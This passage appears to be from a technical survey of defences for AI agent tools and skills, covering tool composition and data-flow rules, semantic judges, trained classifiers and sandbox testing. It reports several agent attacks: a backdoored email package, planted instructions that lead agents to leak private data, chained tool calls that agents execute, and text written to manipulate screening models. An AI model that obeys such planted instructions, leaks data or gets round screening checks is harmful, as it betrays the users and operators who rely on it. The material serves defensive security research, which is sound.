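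Neither their rule nor a hash of the definition detects a change to a tool's code when the definition stays the same. Such a change occurred in September 2025 in postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. An outside developer had published it under Postmark's name, without Postmark's involvement, on npm, the main directory of JavaScript packages, and had built up trust over 15 harmless versions. According to The Hacker News (2025), version 1.0.16 appeared on 17 September. It added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. The security company Koi discovered the change, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the package as malicious on 26 September.

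Koi guessed from 1,500 weekly downloads that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News reported only 1,643 downloads in total, so the guess is probably too high.

Every version would have looked like an email tool to a name filter. Koi reported that the added line was the only change in version 1.0.16, so a hash of the tool definition would still have matched. A hash of the package would have changed, but it had also changed with each harmless update, and a user who had approved those would probably have approved this one. Comparing the description with the code might have found the hidden copy, since DCIChecker detected all 40 of the artificial data leaks, but DCIChecker reads only Python. Users who had pinned their installation to version 1.0.15 would not have received the extra line. The developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not help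 users who had updated, because their installed copies continued to forward email.

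## Harmless tools that are harmful together

Pinning a tool and comparing its description with its code can show at most that the tool matches its definition. The office assistant's `read_file` and `send_message` could both pass these checks, and the agent could still use them to send a private file to a stranger. This is an example of *composition*, the use of several tools together to produce an effect that none of them produces alone.

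Invariant Labs demonstrated such a leak with an agent connected to GitHub. The agent read text from an outsider and acted on it by writing details from the user's private projects, including the user's salary, into a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The company points out that nobody had to compromise a tool. The user had good reason to trust the tools the agent used.

### Computing what a set of tools can reach

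*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a way to calculate the effects of combining capabilities. It represents capabilities and the rules connecting them as a directed hypergraph. A rule (S, T) means that an agent with all the capabilities in the set S also obtains those in T. In an ordinary graph, each arrow starts at a single point, so it can only mean that one capability is enough to obtain another.

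The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), is everything an agent can reach if it starts with A. To compute it, start with A and keep adding whatever the rules allow until nothing new appears:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ ⋃ T, over all rules (S, T) with S ⊆ Cᵢ

For the office assistant, let r stand for reading private files, s for sending messages to outsiders, and d for disclosing a private file. The only rule is ({r, s}, {d}), and the screener is meant to prevent d.

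| Starting set | Does the rule apply? | Closure | Disclosure possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {r} | No, s is missing | {r} | No |
| {s} | No, r is missing | {s} | No |
| {r, s} | Yes | {r, s, d} | Yes |

Two safe sets can therefore form an unsafe one. This is Spera's central theorem, and its proof is an example like this one, with three capabilities and one rule.

### Why a filter can't express the rule one tool at a time

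A filter that judges each tool separately cannot allow two tools individually and forbid them together, because an agent may have any combination of the tools it accepts. For example, a screener may want to allow an agent with only `read_file` and an agent with only `send_message`, but forbid an agent with both. If the filter accepts both tools, it allows the forbidden combination. If it rejects either one, it also forbids an agent that should be allowed.

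The argument applies however the filter reaches its decisions, whether by a word list, a language model that reads descriptions, or a perfect analysis of each tool's code.

The same reasoning shows exactly when judging tools separately is good enough. Call a set of tools *minimal unsafe* if it can reach a forbidden effect but no longer can once any one tool is removed. A one-at-a-time filter can be right about every combination only if each minimal unsafe set contains a single tool. For the office assistant, suppose that `run_command` can both read files and use the network, and that `fetch_url` can send data out in a web address. The minimal unsafe sets are then:

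- {`run_command`}
- {`read_file`, `send_message`}
- {`read_file`, `fetch_url`}

The hypothetical name filter from earlier, with its threshold of 40, rejects `run_command`, which blocks the single-tool set. The remaining four tools can form 16 toolsets (counting the empty one), and six of those sets still allow the disclosure.

Judging tools separately can ensure safety if the screener also rejects tools that are harmless on their own. A filter that rejected both `read_file` and `run_command` would guarantee that no private file leaks through these tools, but it would also forbid an agent that only reads files. Spera therefore goes a little too far in concluding that a system has no formal guarantee of safety if its developers check components individually and then combine them.

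### An old problem, and a common one

Spera concedes that the phenomenon isn't new. Logicians have long known that two sets of facts can jointly imply something that neither implies alone, and security researchers have studied for decades how people combine permissions to gain more power than anyone meant to give them. Spera claims to contribute a precise account of the phenomenon for AI agents.

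Parisel (2026) traces some of the history of this problem in security in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman formalised the question of whether a user can acquire a right through a series of permitted steps, and showed that it is generally difficult to decide. Companies also practise separation of duty, for example by not letting the same employee both submit an invoice and approve its payment. Each permission is fine alone, so the company needs a rule against one employee holding both.

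Spera analysed 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% had at least one step that required several capabilities together. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench G3 and 36.5% in TaskBench.

Most of these dependencies are probably harmless. In Spera's worked example, a travel agent needs a user profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can find the best overall price. The 42.6% figure suggests that rules with several conditions are needed to describe what agents do. It does not show that 42.6% of the sequences were dangerous. An automated rule identified the dependencies, and people checked only a tenth of the sequences. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two more benchmarks but had no results yet.

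### Searching real servers for chains

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, looked for dangerous combinations in 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, which they had collected between April and July 2025. Their program, SCAN-MCP, works in three stages:

1. It finds the code behind each tool, including the functions in the same project that the tool calls.
2. A language model lists where each tool's data comes from and what the tool can do with it. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model then judges whether the output or side effects of one could feed or enable the other. The program joins these links into chains of up to four tools, and keeps those that start with untrusted input and end in an operation such as running a command or contacting the network.
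3. The model writes a test for each remaining chain and specifies an effect that someone could observe, such as a new file or a running program.

The researchers call the result a *reported* finding. It becomes a *confirmed* finding only if a person runs the test in an isolated computer and sees the specified effect. They attempted this for every report from a sample of 100 servers:

| | Single-tool findings | Tool-chain findings | Total |
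|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, all 10,121 servers | 18,701 | 8,422 | 27,123 |
| Reported, 100 sampled servers | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Confirmed, 100 sampled servers | 105 | 19 | 124 |

The researchers then tested whether the effects of the 19 confirmed chains depended on the combination of tools. They ran only the last tool of each chain, from the same starting conditions and with several kinds of input, and none of the 19 effects occurred. A reviewer who tested each of these last tools alone in this way would have found nothing wrong with it.

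In one confirmed chain, three tools on a browser-control server opened a page, clicked on it and uploaded a file. Each is an ordinary browser action, but together they sent a private file to an outside website. The developers of a widely used server with this problem first considered it outside their security policy, then fixed it about two weeks later. On another server, one tool saved files and another ran terminal commands but refused dangerous ones. The safety check examined only the text of a command, not the files it used, so the two tools together could do things that the command tool was supposed to refuse.

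The sample is too small to establish that 95% of the 8,422 reported chains are real. It contained only 20 chain reports, and the 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers. At the average rate for the whole collection, its 100 servers would have had about 83 reports. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of the chain reports in the collection but none in the sample, so the reliability of reports for large servers is unknown. Some reports probably overlap too, since grouping similar ones reduces the 8,422 to 6,848.

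SCAN-MCP also misses chains. When the researchers turned off its filters, it reported 96 chains in the sample, and they confirmed 27. The filters had removed 68 of the unconfirmed reports but also eight of the confirmed chains.

Three other scanners, including those from Cisco and Tencent, reported no chains in the same sample because the versions tested examined each tool separately. A language model that simply read each project's code reported eight chains, six of which were real.

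SCAN-MCP considers only tools on the same server, but an agent often uses several servers. Checking every combination in advance would be expensive. Zha and colleagues report a cost of about $0.0004 for each ordered pair of tools, so comparing all 90,200 tools with one another would take about 8 billion comparisons and cost over $3 million, not counting chains of three or four tools. An agent with 50 tools has 2,450 pairs, which would cost about a dollar to check. Checking combinations therefore makes more sense in the application where a user brings the tools together than in a public directory.

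### A count of the risky ingredients

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that combine three types of tool across servers. An *ingestion* tool brings in outside text, which may contain an attacker's instructions. A *private-access* tool reads sensitive data, and a *network* tool sends data out. The researchers examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers.

A language model first classified the tools by their definitions, and three reviewers checked its answers. This left 5,666 tools that looked risky. The researchers then ran them through the code editor Cursor and confirmed that 1,062, or 8.7% of all the tools, could play at least one of the three roles:

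| | Tools | Servers, as stated | Servers, from the breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | 487 | 128 | 127 |
| Private access | 406 | 155 | 156 |
| Network | 190 | 96 | 96 |
| At least one type | 1,062 | 370 | 368 |
| All three types | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The paper gives some server counts both directly and as a breakdown by combination, and the two versions differ by one or two servers. Either way, about 27% of servers have at least one risky tool. The tool counts are consistent, though the counts by type add up to more than 1,062 because some tools have several types.

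Only two servers had all three types, and only nine had more than one type, so a screener who checked each server separately for the full combination would pass nearly all of them. But across the whole collection, there are about 38 million ways to choose one tool of each type. These are too many to list by name, though one rule about the three types covers them all.

A set-level rule works only if someone assigns each tool the correct type. When the researchers ran the tools that looked risky from their definitions, they confirmed fewer than one in five as risky. This was partly because many servers needed accounts or software that the researchers didn't have, so the true number of risky tools is probably higher than the 1,062 they confirmed. Still, a set-level rule that takes its types from definitions has the same weaknesses as any definition filter. An operator could also evade it by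 splitting a forbidden function among several harmless-looking tools.

To test whether the combinations work, Zhao, Hou and colleagues assembled ten chains from mostly popular tools and planted instructions in material that the agent would read. They ran each chain ten times, with Cursor set to approve every call. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that never worked combined tools for reading web pages, retrieving work plans and naming music collections. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to follow a chain of unrelated tools.

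A dangerous combination of tools makes a leak possible, but whether one occurs also depends on the model. In further tests of one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 leaked the data in 45 of 60.

A model has less reason for suspicion when the requests come from the user. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 483 chains of tool calls in which every step but the last was harmless on its own. On average, the agents carried out the harmful last step in 91.2% of cases.

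### Would a rule against combinations forbid useful agents?

One objection to banning risky combinations is that useful agents need them. The office assistant's original task was to summarise a file of notes and send the summary to a colleague, which requires both `read_file` and `send_message`. Under the rules above, the largest safe toolsets are {`read_file`, `write_file`} and {`write_file`, `fetch_url`, `send_message`}. The user would have to choose between an assistant that can read files and one that can send messages.

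Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. But Willison also calls access to private data "one of the most common purposes of tools in the first place". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of the same three properties within a session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta's example is an email assistant, which needs all three because it reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies.

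The census gives a rough idea of how many agents a strict version of this rule would reject. Suppose an agent's tools are a random selection from the 12,230 that Zhao, Hou and colleagues examined. The chance that the selection includes all three types depends on its size:

| Number of tools | Chance of having all three types |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 38% |
| 100 | 75% |

Real users choose tools for a purpose, and many want email, files and the web, so their agents probably reach the full combination with far fewer tools. Nearly all of these users mean no harm. A rule that rejected every agent with the combination would therefore have a very high false positive rate, which would rise as agents acquired more tools.

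A weaker rule that required all three types would also miss some misuse. The three-part combination describes attacks by outsiders, who need a way to get their instructions to the agent. A user who wants to leak a file can ask the agent directly, so the agent needs only a network tool and access to private data. An agent that reads only trusted material would satisfy Meta's rule and could still leak the file at that user's request. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover every threat and should supplement other precautions.

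### Restricting where data goes

The best reply to the objection is that a set-level rule can forbid certain flows of data between tools instead of forbidding the tools themselves. Meta's email assistant could keep its access to the inbox and to strangers' messages if it sent new emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a person had checked the draft. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems.

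A simple flow rule gives every file and recipient a level, with 0 for public and 1 for internal. Let ℓ be the highest level of anything the agent has read in the session, and let c(x) be the highest level that recipient x may see. The agent may send something to x only if:

ℓ ≤ c(x)

This is a small case of a much older idea. As Parisel notes, Denning's foundational work on information flow expressed such policies as a set of security classes and a relation specifying which classes can flow to which.

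With this rule, the office assistant can have both `read_file` and `send_message`:

| What the agent has read | What it tries to do next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only public pages | Send a summary to a customer | Allowed |
| Internal notes | Send a summary to a colleague | Allowed |
| Internal notes | Send the notes to a stranger | Blocked |
| Internal notes | Download a page from an outside website | Blocked, because the address could contain data |
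| Internal notes | Ask a supplier when a delivery will arrive | Blocked, although the message is harmless |

The assistant can now do its original job, and the private file stays inside the company. A filter that only accepts or rejects tools couldn't achieve both.

The last row of the table is a false positive. Once the agent has read one internal file, the rule treats everything the agent writes as internal, so a long session can leave it unable to contact anyone outside. The user could start a new session for the supplier's message. More precise rules would require software that tracks individual pieces of data while the agent runs.

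A company can also let a person approve the blocked messages, as Meta suggests, but this works only if the person reads them. According to Anthropic usage statistics cited by Zhao, Hou and colleagues, about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let their agent act without any approvals. Meta acknowledges that some uses in high demand will be hard to fit within its rule, such as agents that work in the background, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

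The rule also has to cover data that passes between agents. Suppose one agent reads internal files and saves summaries in a shared folder, while another reads that folder and writes to customers. Neither agent has a forbidden combination of tools, but together they can disclose a file's contents. Parisel proposes mapping all the agents in a company, with an arrow from one to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can communicate directly. To limit the number of arrows, the company sets a threshold for how far apart and how sensitive the connected systems must be. Raising the threshold removes harmless connections from the map but may also remove a dangerous one. An arrow shows only that one agent could influence another, and Parisel gives no measurements of how often this leads to harm.

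Some combinations of tools do harm without leaking private data. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested agent skills that caused almost no harm separately. When the agent could use one skill to find a target and another to act on it, 33.6% of the trials ended in a harmful change, such as an unwanted file modification. In another test, the agent approved 15.7% of risky requests without input from another skill, and 27.0% after a different skill had supplied a review or audit finding. The finding was only advice, but the agent apparently treated it as permission. A rule about private data wouldn't have blocked these approvals, because they didn't require the agent to disclose anything.

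## Checks that read meaning instead of words

A rule about combinations of tools works only if someone has classified each tool correctly, and word lists classify tools poorly. A *semantic check* classifies a tool by what its definition means. Developers can train a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort text into classes such as harmful and harmless. They can also prompt a general language model to classify a tool from its name, description and schema.

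Semantic checks should make renaming much less useful. If the agent can tell from a definition that the tool runs commands, a judge of similar ability should be able to tell too. Someone evading the check then has to explain the tool elsewhere, such as in the system prompt, or hide the harmful behavior in the tool's code.

### What a judge looks for

The COPEX benchmark includes a judge of this kind. Birhan and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each tool's name, description and schema when a server registered the tool. Their prompt describes two groups of risks:

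- **Manipulation:** instructions to the agent in a description, claims that a tool is trusted or exempt from review, parameters that direct the agent to pass on passwords, and names that imitate well-known tools.
- **Dangerous capabilities:** reading stored secrets, running arbitrary commands, changing system settings, and reaching internal administration pages.

The prompt also lists 14 examples of unsafe names, such as `run_shell` and `get_secret`, so this semantic check is partly a name filter. But under the prompt, powerful tools can be legitimate "if their purpose is clear and constrained". The judge should flag a tool if its capabilities exceed its stated purpose or if it exposes sensitive resources without justification. The judge answers SAFE or UNSAFE and gives a short one-sentence reason.

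Given the office assistant's five tools, such a judge would probably flag `run_command` and accept the rest. It could also flag a weather tool that takes a password, which a word filter could do only if someone had written a rule for it. However, the same person writes the tool's stated purpose and capabilities, so the judge checks whether the two are consistent, not whether they are true.

In the experiment, the software removed flagged tools from the agent's list. The judge also read everything that tools returned, using a different prompt. The researchers ran eight attacks on agents with four different models, 20 runs per attack with the judge and 20 without it. The average success rate fell from 80.6% to 53.8%, but the effect varied greatly:

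| Attack | Success without the judge | Success with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that cause needless calls to other tools | 75% | 75% |
| Descriptions that change or redirect the user's arguments | 55% | 50% |
| A tool that imitates a legitimate tool's name | 60% | 60% |
| A server that imitates a legitimate server's name | 90% | 95% |
| Schemas that don't match the code | 85% | 0% |
| A tool list that changes during the session | 85% | 15% |
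| Requests that expose the internal tool list | 95% | 35% |
| Redirecting the connection to another server | 100% | 100% |

A single run changes a rate by five points, so the small differences mean little. The judge had almost no effect on attacks that work through descriptions and names, although its prompt covers both. It did better when tool results contained evidence of the attack, such as a changed tool list.

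The zero for mismatched schemas is probably misleading. A separate judge that read only the user's request also reduced that attack to zero, so the wording of the test requests may have revealed the attack. Using both judges lowered the average attack success rate to 41.2%. The experiment included only attacks, so it doesn't show how many harmless tools the judge would have blocked.

### Learning from labelled examples

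A trained classifier can do very well on text that resembles its training data. Mattsson and colleagues trained three classifiers on poisoned descriptions from MCPTox and harmless ones from popular servers. All three correctly classified every one of 142 held-out descriptions. Cisco's unmodified pattern rules caught 10 of the 48 poisoned descriptions in that set and flagged 6 of the 94 harmless ones.

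These results don't show that the classifiers understood the descriptions, because one of the three used only weighted word counts. Another relied heavily on words such as "must", "should" and "will", which also appear in legitimate instructions. All the poisoned descriptions came from one benchmark, so the classifiers may have learned its style.

A larger test comes from Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, who trained a small language model to screen agent skills. A skill's main instruction file is much longer than most tool descriptions, typically well over a thousand tokens, so it gives a classifier more to work with. SkillScreen reads this file together with a fixed sentence, "This AI agent skill is malicious." It then computes three numbers: zₑ for how strongly the file supports the sentence, z_c for how strongly it contradicts it, and zₙ for neither. The skill's score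 is:

s = exp(zₑ) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z_c) + exp(zₙ))

For example, if zₑ = 2, z_c = 0 and zₙ = −1, the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 0.37) = 0.84. By default, SkillScreen flags a skill that scores at least 0.5. Directory operators who want to miss fewer attacks can lower the threshold.

The researchers adjusted about 0.1% of the parameters in an existing 2-billion-parameter model, using 6,814 labelled skills from *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines public collections. In one test, the malicious skills belonged to attack families that the model had not seen, but the harmless skills came from familiar sources. In another, the researchers trained the model afresh and tested it only on skills from new sources.

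The table compares SkillScreen with four alternatives. The static scanner, SkillSpector, matches risky patterns, and the word-count classifier learned from the same examples as SkillScreen. The "alarms true" columns show the result of applying each pair of rates to the imaginary directory of 10,000 items, 50 of them harmful.

| Check | Familiar sources: caught | Harmless flagged | Alarms true | New sources: caught | Harmless flagged | Alarms true |
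|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | 10.5% | 0.7% | 7% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Word-count classifier | 94.6% | 8.9% | 5% | 95.6% | 62.4% | 0.8% |
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 13% | 97.3% | 36.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 72.1% | 0.7% | 34% | 42.8% | 0.9% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight examples | 87.9% | 2.5% | 15% | 60.4% | 2.2% | 12% |

SkillScreen caught about nine times as many malicious skills as the static scanner. But the word-count classifier caught nearly as many as SkillScreen, so most of the gain came from learning from thousands of examples. SkillScreen's main advantage over that classifier was that it flagged far fewer harmless skills.

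Both flagged far more harmless skills when the sources were unfamiliar. SkillScreen flagged 36.0% of them, and the word-count classifier flagged 62.4%. One of these sources contained 90 harmless and 90 malicious skills made from the same template. Only their commands differed. For example, a harmless skill might show free disk space, while a malicious one might delete files. SkillScreen flagged all 180, while GPT-5.5 flagged none of the 90 harmless ones. SkillScreen had apparently learned to associate the form of these skills with attacks, whereas GPT-5.5 responded to the commands.

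New authors constantly submit skills to public directories, so the results for new sources probably better indicate how SkillScreen would perform there. The researchers recommend training on harmless skills from more sources.

GPT-5.5, by contrast, raises few false alarms, which makes its verdicts more useful to a reviewer, but it missed more than half of the malicious skills from new sources. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because GPT-5.5 gives only a limited number of different probabilities. To catch 99% of the malicious skills in the test with familiar sources, it would have to flag 91% of the harmless ones, compared with 22.6% for SkillScreen. Newer models may do better.

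Huang, Quan and colleagues also tested whether rewording defeats SkillScreen. They had a language model paraphrase every sentence in 200 malicious skills, and the detection rate barely changed, from 96.6% to 96.0%. But the rate fell to 67.5% when they changed the files so that the text no longer stated which commands the skills ran, even though the skills were just as harmful.

### When the text is plausible

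A check that understands the text better also doesn't help if the text gives a convincing reason for something harmful. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools whose definitions lead an agent to hand over private information, such as the user's conversation history. The study tested 200 of these tools and 200 harmless ones with MCPScan, the AntGroup scanner mentioned earlier. In one stage, a language model labels each description as malicious, suspect or safe. It flagged none of the malicious tools and 1% of the harmless ones. Three general detectors of prompt injection missed 97% to 100% of the malicious tools.

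Jia and colleagues attribute these misses to the text, which was plausible and contained no openly malicious instructions but still influenced agents. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, chose the malicious tool from a set of 20 in 22 of 100 trials. A pretext that works on an agent may therefore also work on the judge model.

One could instead prompt the judge to decide whether a tool needs the information it requests. Jia and colleagues didn't test this, and the answer would often be unclear. Many legitimate tools need part of the conversation to work, so a strict judge would reject many of them.

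A tool can also enable misuse when its definition accurately describes its code. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) examined tools that a customer can use to waste a provider's computing resources. Each tool reports accurate information and finishes normally, and it wastes resources only in combination with a particular kind of user request. The researchers ran five industrial scanners on 22 such tools, and none of the scanners flagged any of them. Four scanners relied on patterns and similar rules, and the fifth was a language-model review that also read the source code.

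Two research detectors did slightly better. In the researchers' reproductions, DCIChecker, which compares descriptions with code, flagged three of the 22 tools, and Connor flagged one. The sample is small, with only 16 distinct texts, and the records don't identify the model that did the language-model review. But even a perfect comparison of text and code would have found no false descriptions. Here again, the misuse comes from combining tools, so checking each tool separately isn't enough.

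The evidence supports a fairly clear distinction between checks that read only the definition and checks that also read the code:

| What gets past a word filter | A judge that reads the definition | A judge that also reads the code |
|---|---|---|
| New wording with the same meaning | Usually catches it | Usually catches it |
| A definition that conceals what the code does | Misses it unless the text is suspicious | Often catches it |
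| A plausible reason for requesting private data | Missed it in the ContextLeak test | Not properly tested |
| An honest tool that is harmful with a certain request | Misses it | Missed it in the OverServe test |

The second row follows from the earlier argument about identical definitions, which applies however well a judge reads.

### Reading the code as well

Huang, Quan and colleagues also trained a version of SkillScreen that reads a skill's supporting files. It caught 99.0% of the malicious packages in a test of 811 and flagged only 0.33% of the harmless ones. At those rates, about 60% of the alarms in the imaginary directory would be correct. But all the training and test packages came from one benchmark. The text-only version's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the sources changed, and this version's could too.

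A prompted model can also read a whole package. In *SkillSecurer*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 examine 345 skills, each with a known harmful change inserted. It found the change in all of them. The researchers counted a success only if the model located the change itself, because a scanner can flag a malicious skill for an unrelated reason.

The model also flagged 17.6% of 954 publicly available skills, and human reviewers confirmed 84% of these results. Most were weaknesses such as exposed passwords or unsafe downloads, which a careless developer can introduce without meaning harm.

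*MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of skills whose behaviour researchers verified by running them, also concludes that detectors need to consider a skill's task, code and instructions together.

*TRUSTDESC* (2026) replaces the tool author's description. Its software extracts the relevant code, generates a new description from it, and then runs the tool to check that description. The agent therefore never reads instructions that an attacker put in the original.

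All these methods need the tool's code, so they don't work on a stranger's remote server. A model provider could use them on an operator's tools only if the operator shared the code and the provider could confirm that the tools were running it.

### What the checks cost

It costs much less to have a language model read text than code. Huang, Quan and colleagues paid $4.30 to $8.80 per 1,000 skills for the more expensive models, including GPT-5.5, and $0.80 to $1.20 for smaller ones. If each of the 3,657 daily releases in Schipper's index were about as long as a skill, the more expensive models could read them all for $16 to $32 a day. The language-model scan of server code described earlier would cost around $1,800. SkillScreen could read the same releases in about 17 minutes on part of one graphics processor.

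Human review takes much longer. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing SkillScreen's alarms in the imaginary directory would take 31 hours if the skills came from familiar sources and about 300 hours if they came from new ones.

A directory could reduce this work by having SkillScreen read everything and GPT-5.5 read only what SkillScreen flagged. With SkillScreen set to catch about 99% of attacks, this combination caught 71.8% of the malicious skills from familiar sources and flagged 0.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 alone caught 72.1% and flagged 0.7%, but in the combination it would have to read only about 22% of the imaginary directory. The combination still misses every malicious skill that GPT-5.5 misses, because GPT-5.5 makes the final decision.

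### When the text addresses the judge

A language model that screens a poisoned tool description reads the same instructions as the agent it protects. An attacker can also write text aimed at the screening model, such as a claim that someone has already approved the tool.

Developers usually instruct the judge to treat the text as data and ignore any commands in it. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a skill scanner that does this and also searches for common forms of prompt injection. Neither measure shows that the scanner can withstand text designed to manipulate it, and the paper leaves that test to future work. Huang, Quan and colleagues tested SkillScreen on fixed rewrites of malicious skills, but not against attackers who adjust their text after seeing its scores. Detection rates may therefore be lower than those reported above when an attacker has access to the judge.

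Restricting what a check can do limits the damage if an attacker manipulates it. Birhan and colleagues gave their judge no tools, so an attacker who manipulated it could get a wrong verdict but couldn't make it send a file or run a command. SkillScreen can't take such actions either because it only produces a score, although misleading text can still lower that score.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the judge gives no usable answer. Birhan and colleagues let the tool through. This keeps an experiment running but would be risky in a public directory, where an attacker could get a harmful tool accepted by making the judge fail. Huang, Quan and colleagues set a rule that such cases go to a human reviewer.

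## Checks that watch what tools do

A tool's author can write text that misleads a word filter, a language model or both, but has much less control over what a computer records while the tool runs. Behavioural checks don't depend on the author's text. One kind runs a tool in an isolated environment before anyone approves it, which can reveal hidden behaviour in that tool. The other examines each call an agent makes once the tool is in use and allows or refuses it, which can stop the misuse of a tool that has no hidden behaviour.

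### Running a tool before approval

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can run without reaching real files or accounts. The screener puts harmless stand-ins there, calls the tool and keeps three kinds of record:

- **System calls** are a program's requests to the operating system, for instance to start another program. An ordinary program can't open a file or use the network without making one.
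- **File access** covers what the tool read, created, changed or deleted.
- **Network traffic** covers which servers the tool contacted and what it sent them.

Suppose a screener calls `read_file` on a planted file and gets this simplified record:

```
open     notes.txt
read     notes.txt, 2,048 bytes
connect  outside server
send     2,048 bytes
```

A file reader should do what the first two lines show, but it has no obvious reason to do the rest. The record would be the same whatever the tool's name, so renaming `run_command` to `function_01` wouldn't help an evader, who would still need the tool to start a program.

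mcp-sec-audit, the toolkit with the keyword rulebook, also includes a sandbox. It starts an MCP server in a container, and a program called a fuzzer sends the server's tools a series of test inputs, including typical attack strings. Meanwhile, a monitor attached to the core of the operating system logs system calls, file access and network connections. The toolkit then converts the log into capability classes and a risk score.

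Huang and colleagues ran both parts of the toolkit on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static rules, which search code and definitions without running anything, flagged two, and the sandbox flagged all nine.

The static part of the toolkit gave seven servers a score of zero because they used JavaScript, which it doesn't support, so this result doesn't show that they evaded its rules. It flagged both servers that used Python. The test does show that sandboxes have a practical advantage, because a monitor beneath the program works the same way for every programming language.

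The test did not measure false positives, because it included no harmless servers, but the scores give some reason for concern. Five of the JavaScript servers got the same score, 60.7 out of 100, although one had malicious tools, another imitated a trusted name, and a third only used outdated packages. The sandbox may have responded to something that most JavaScript servers do, such as opening certain files when they start. If so, a harmless JavaScript server would also have scored about 60.

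### A sandbox test with harmless skills

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 malicious and 60 harmless agent skills. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried out each skill in a container for up to five minutes, while monitors recorded system calls, network traffic and file changes. The agent had instructions to skip any dangerous step and note what it had skipped.

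The scoring gives more weight to what the monitors recorded than to what the agent reported. A medium-severity pattern scores 70 points if the monitors recorded the action, usually 49 if the only evidence is an instruction in the skill's own files, and at most 25 if only the agent's remarks mention it. A clearly dangerous instruction in the files scores more than 49, even if the agent refused to follow it. A total of 35 or more is a sign of malware.

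Other language models then classified each skill, using different evidence each time. The last column applies the resulting rates to the imaginary directory of 10,000 items, 50 of them harmful.

| Evidence | Malicious caught (of 80) | Harmless flagged (of 60) | Alarms true in the directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 54 | 21 | 1.0% |
| Content and pattern matches | 28 | 3 | 3.4% |
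| Content and sandbox records | 63 | 5 | 4.5% |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 4.9% |

Adding sandbox records to the skill's content cut false alarms from 21 to 5 and caught nine more malicious skills. Some of this improvement may have come from Claude Opus 4.8 rather than from the monitoring, because the evidence included its refusals and comments, and different and probably weaker models reached the verdicts. The study did not separate the two effects.

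Even with all the evidence, about 19 of every 20 alarms in the directory would be false. That estimate is rough because five false alarms among 60 skills are consistent with a false-alarm rate of about 3% to 18%. The researchers also didn't check all the supposedly harmless skills themselves, so a few of the alarms counted as false could have been justified.

A sandbox record still needs interpretation because some actions that can be part of an attack are also common in legitimate software. In one false alarm, a skill called research-lookup included instructions for users to install a vendor's software by downloading and running a script, and it sent an access key to the service the key was for. Its sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold, but the final model still classified it as malware.

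### Declared and observed network use

A sandbox can also test how much tool definitions reveal. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, started with 100 popular MCP repositories and managed to run 33 of them in their main test. They first used the names, descriptions and schemas to classify what each server's tools could do. They then called some of the tools and looked for signs of network use:

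| | Network use observed | No network use observed |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions suggest network use | 5 servers | 14 servers |
| Definitions don't suggest it | 4 servers | 10 servers |

Nine servers showed signs of network use, but the definitions of four of them gave no indication of it. One of the four offered desktop configuration tools but tried to contact an outside server that supports a web browser. Tan and colleagues caution that incomplete descriptions or their classifier's mistakes could explain such cases, so the four servers were not necessarily deceptive. A screener relying on the same classification would still have missed their network use.

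The 14 servers in the other mismatched group show that a sandbox test may miss network use. Their definitions suggested network use, but the test didn't trigger any, perhaps because the tools needed an account or particular arguments. A company that approved servers for offline use because they showed no network activity in a sandbox could have approved all 14. It would be safer to assume that a server uses the network if either its definitions or its behaviour suggests so, which applies to 23 of the 33 servers.

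The researchers also planted unique marker strings in files, tool arguments and environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep passwords. On 12 of the 33 servers, at least one marker came back in text that an agent would read. This isn't always a flaw. One server only repeated an invalid argument in its reply, but another returned the value of an environment variable that could have held a real secret.

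Whether such a disclosure is a fault depends on what the tool should be able to access. *My Credentials, Please* therefore adds a policy to the test. It plants fake credentials, sends the tool a malicious request and a harmless one, and checks whether the files it returns are within the area the policy allows.

### Deciding one call at a time

Running the office assistant's `read_file` and `send_message` in a sandbox would reveal no problem, because both do what they should. A check can stop an agent from using them to leak a file only if it examines the particular call and what happened before it.

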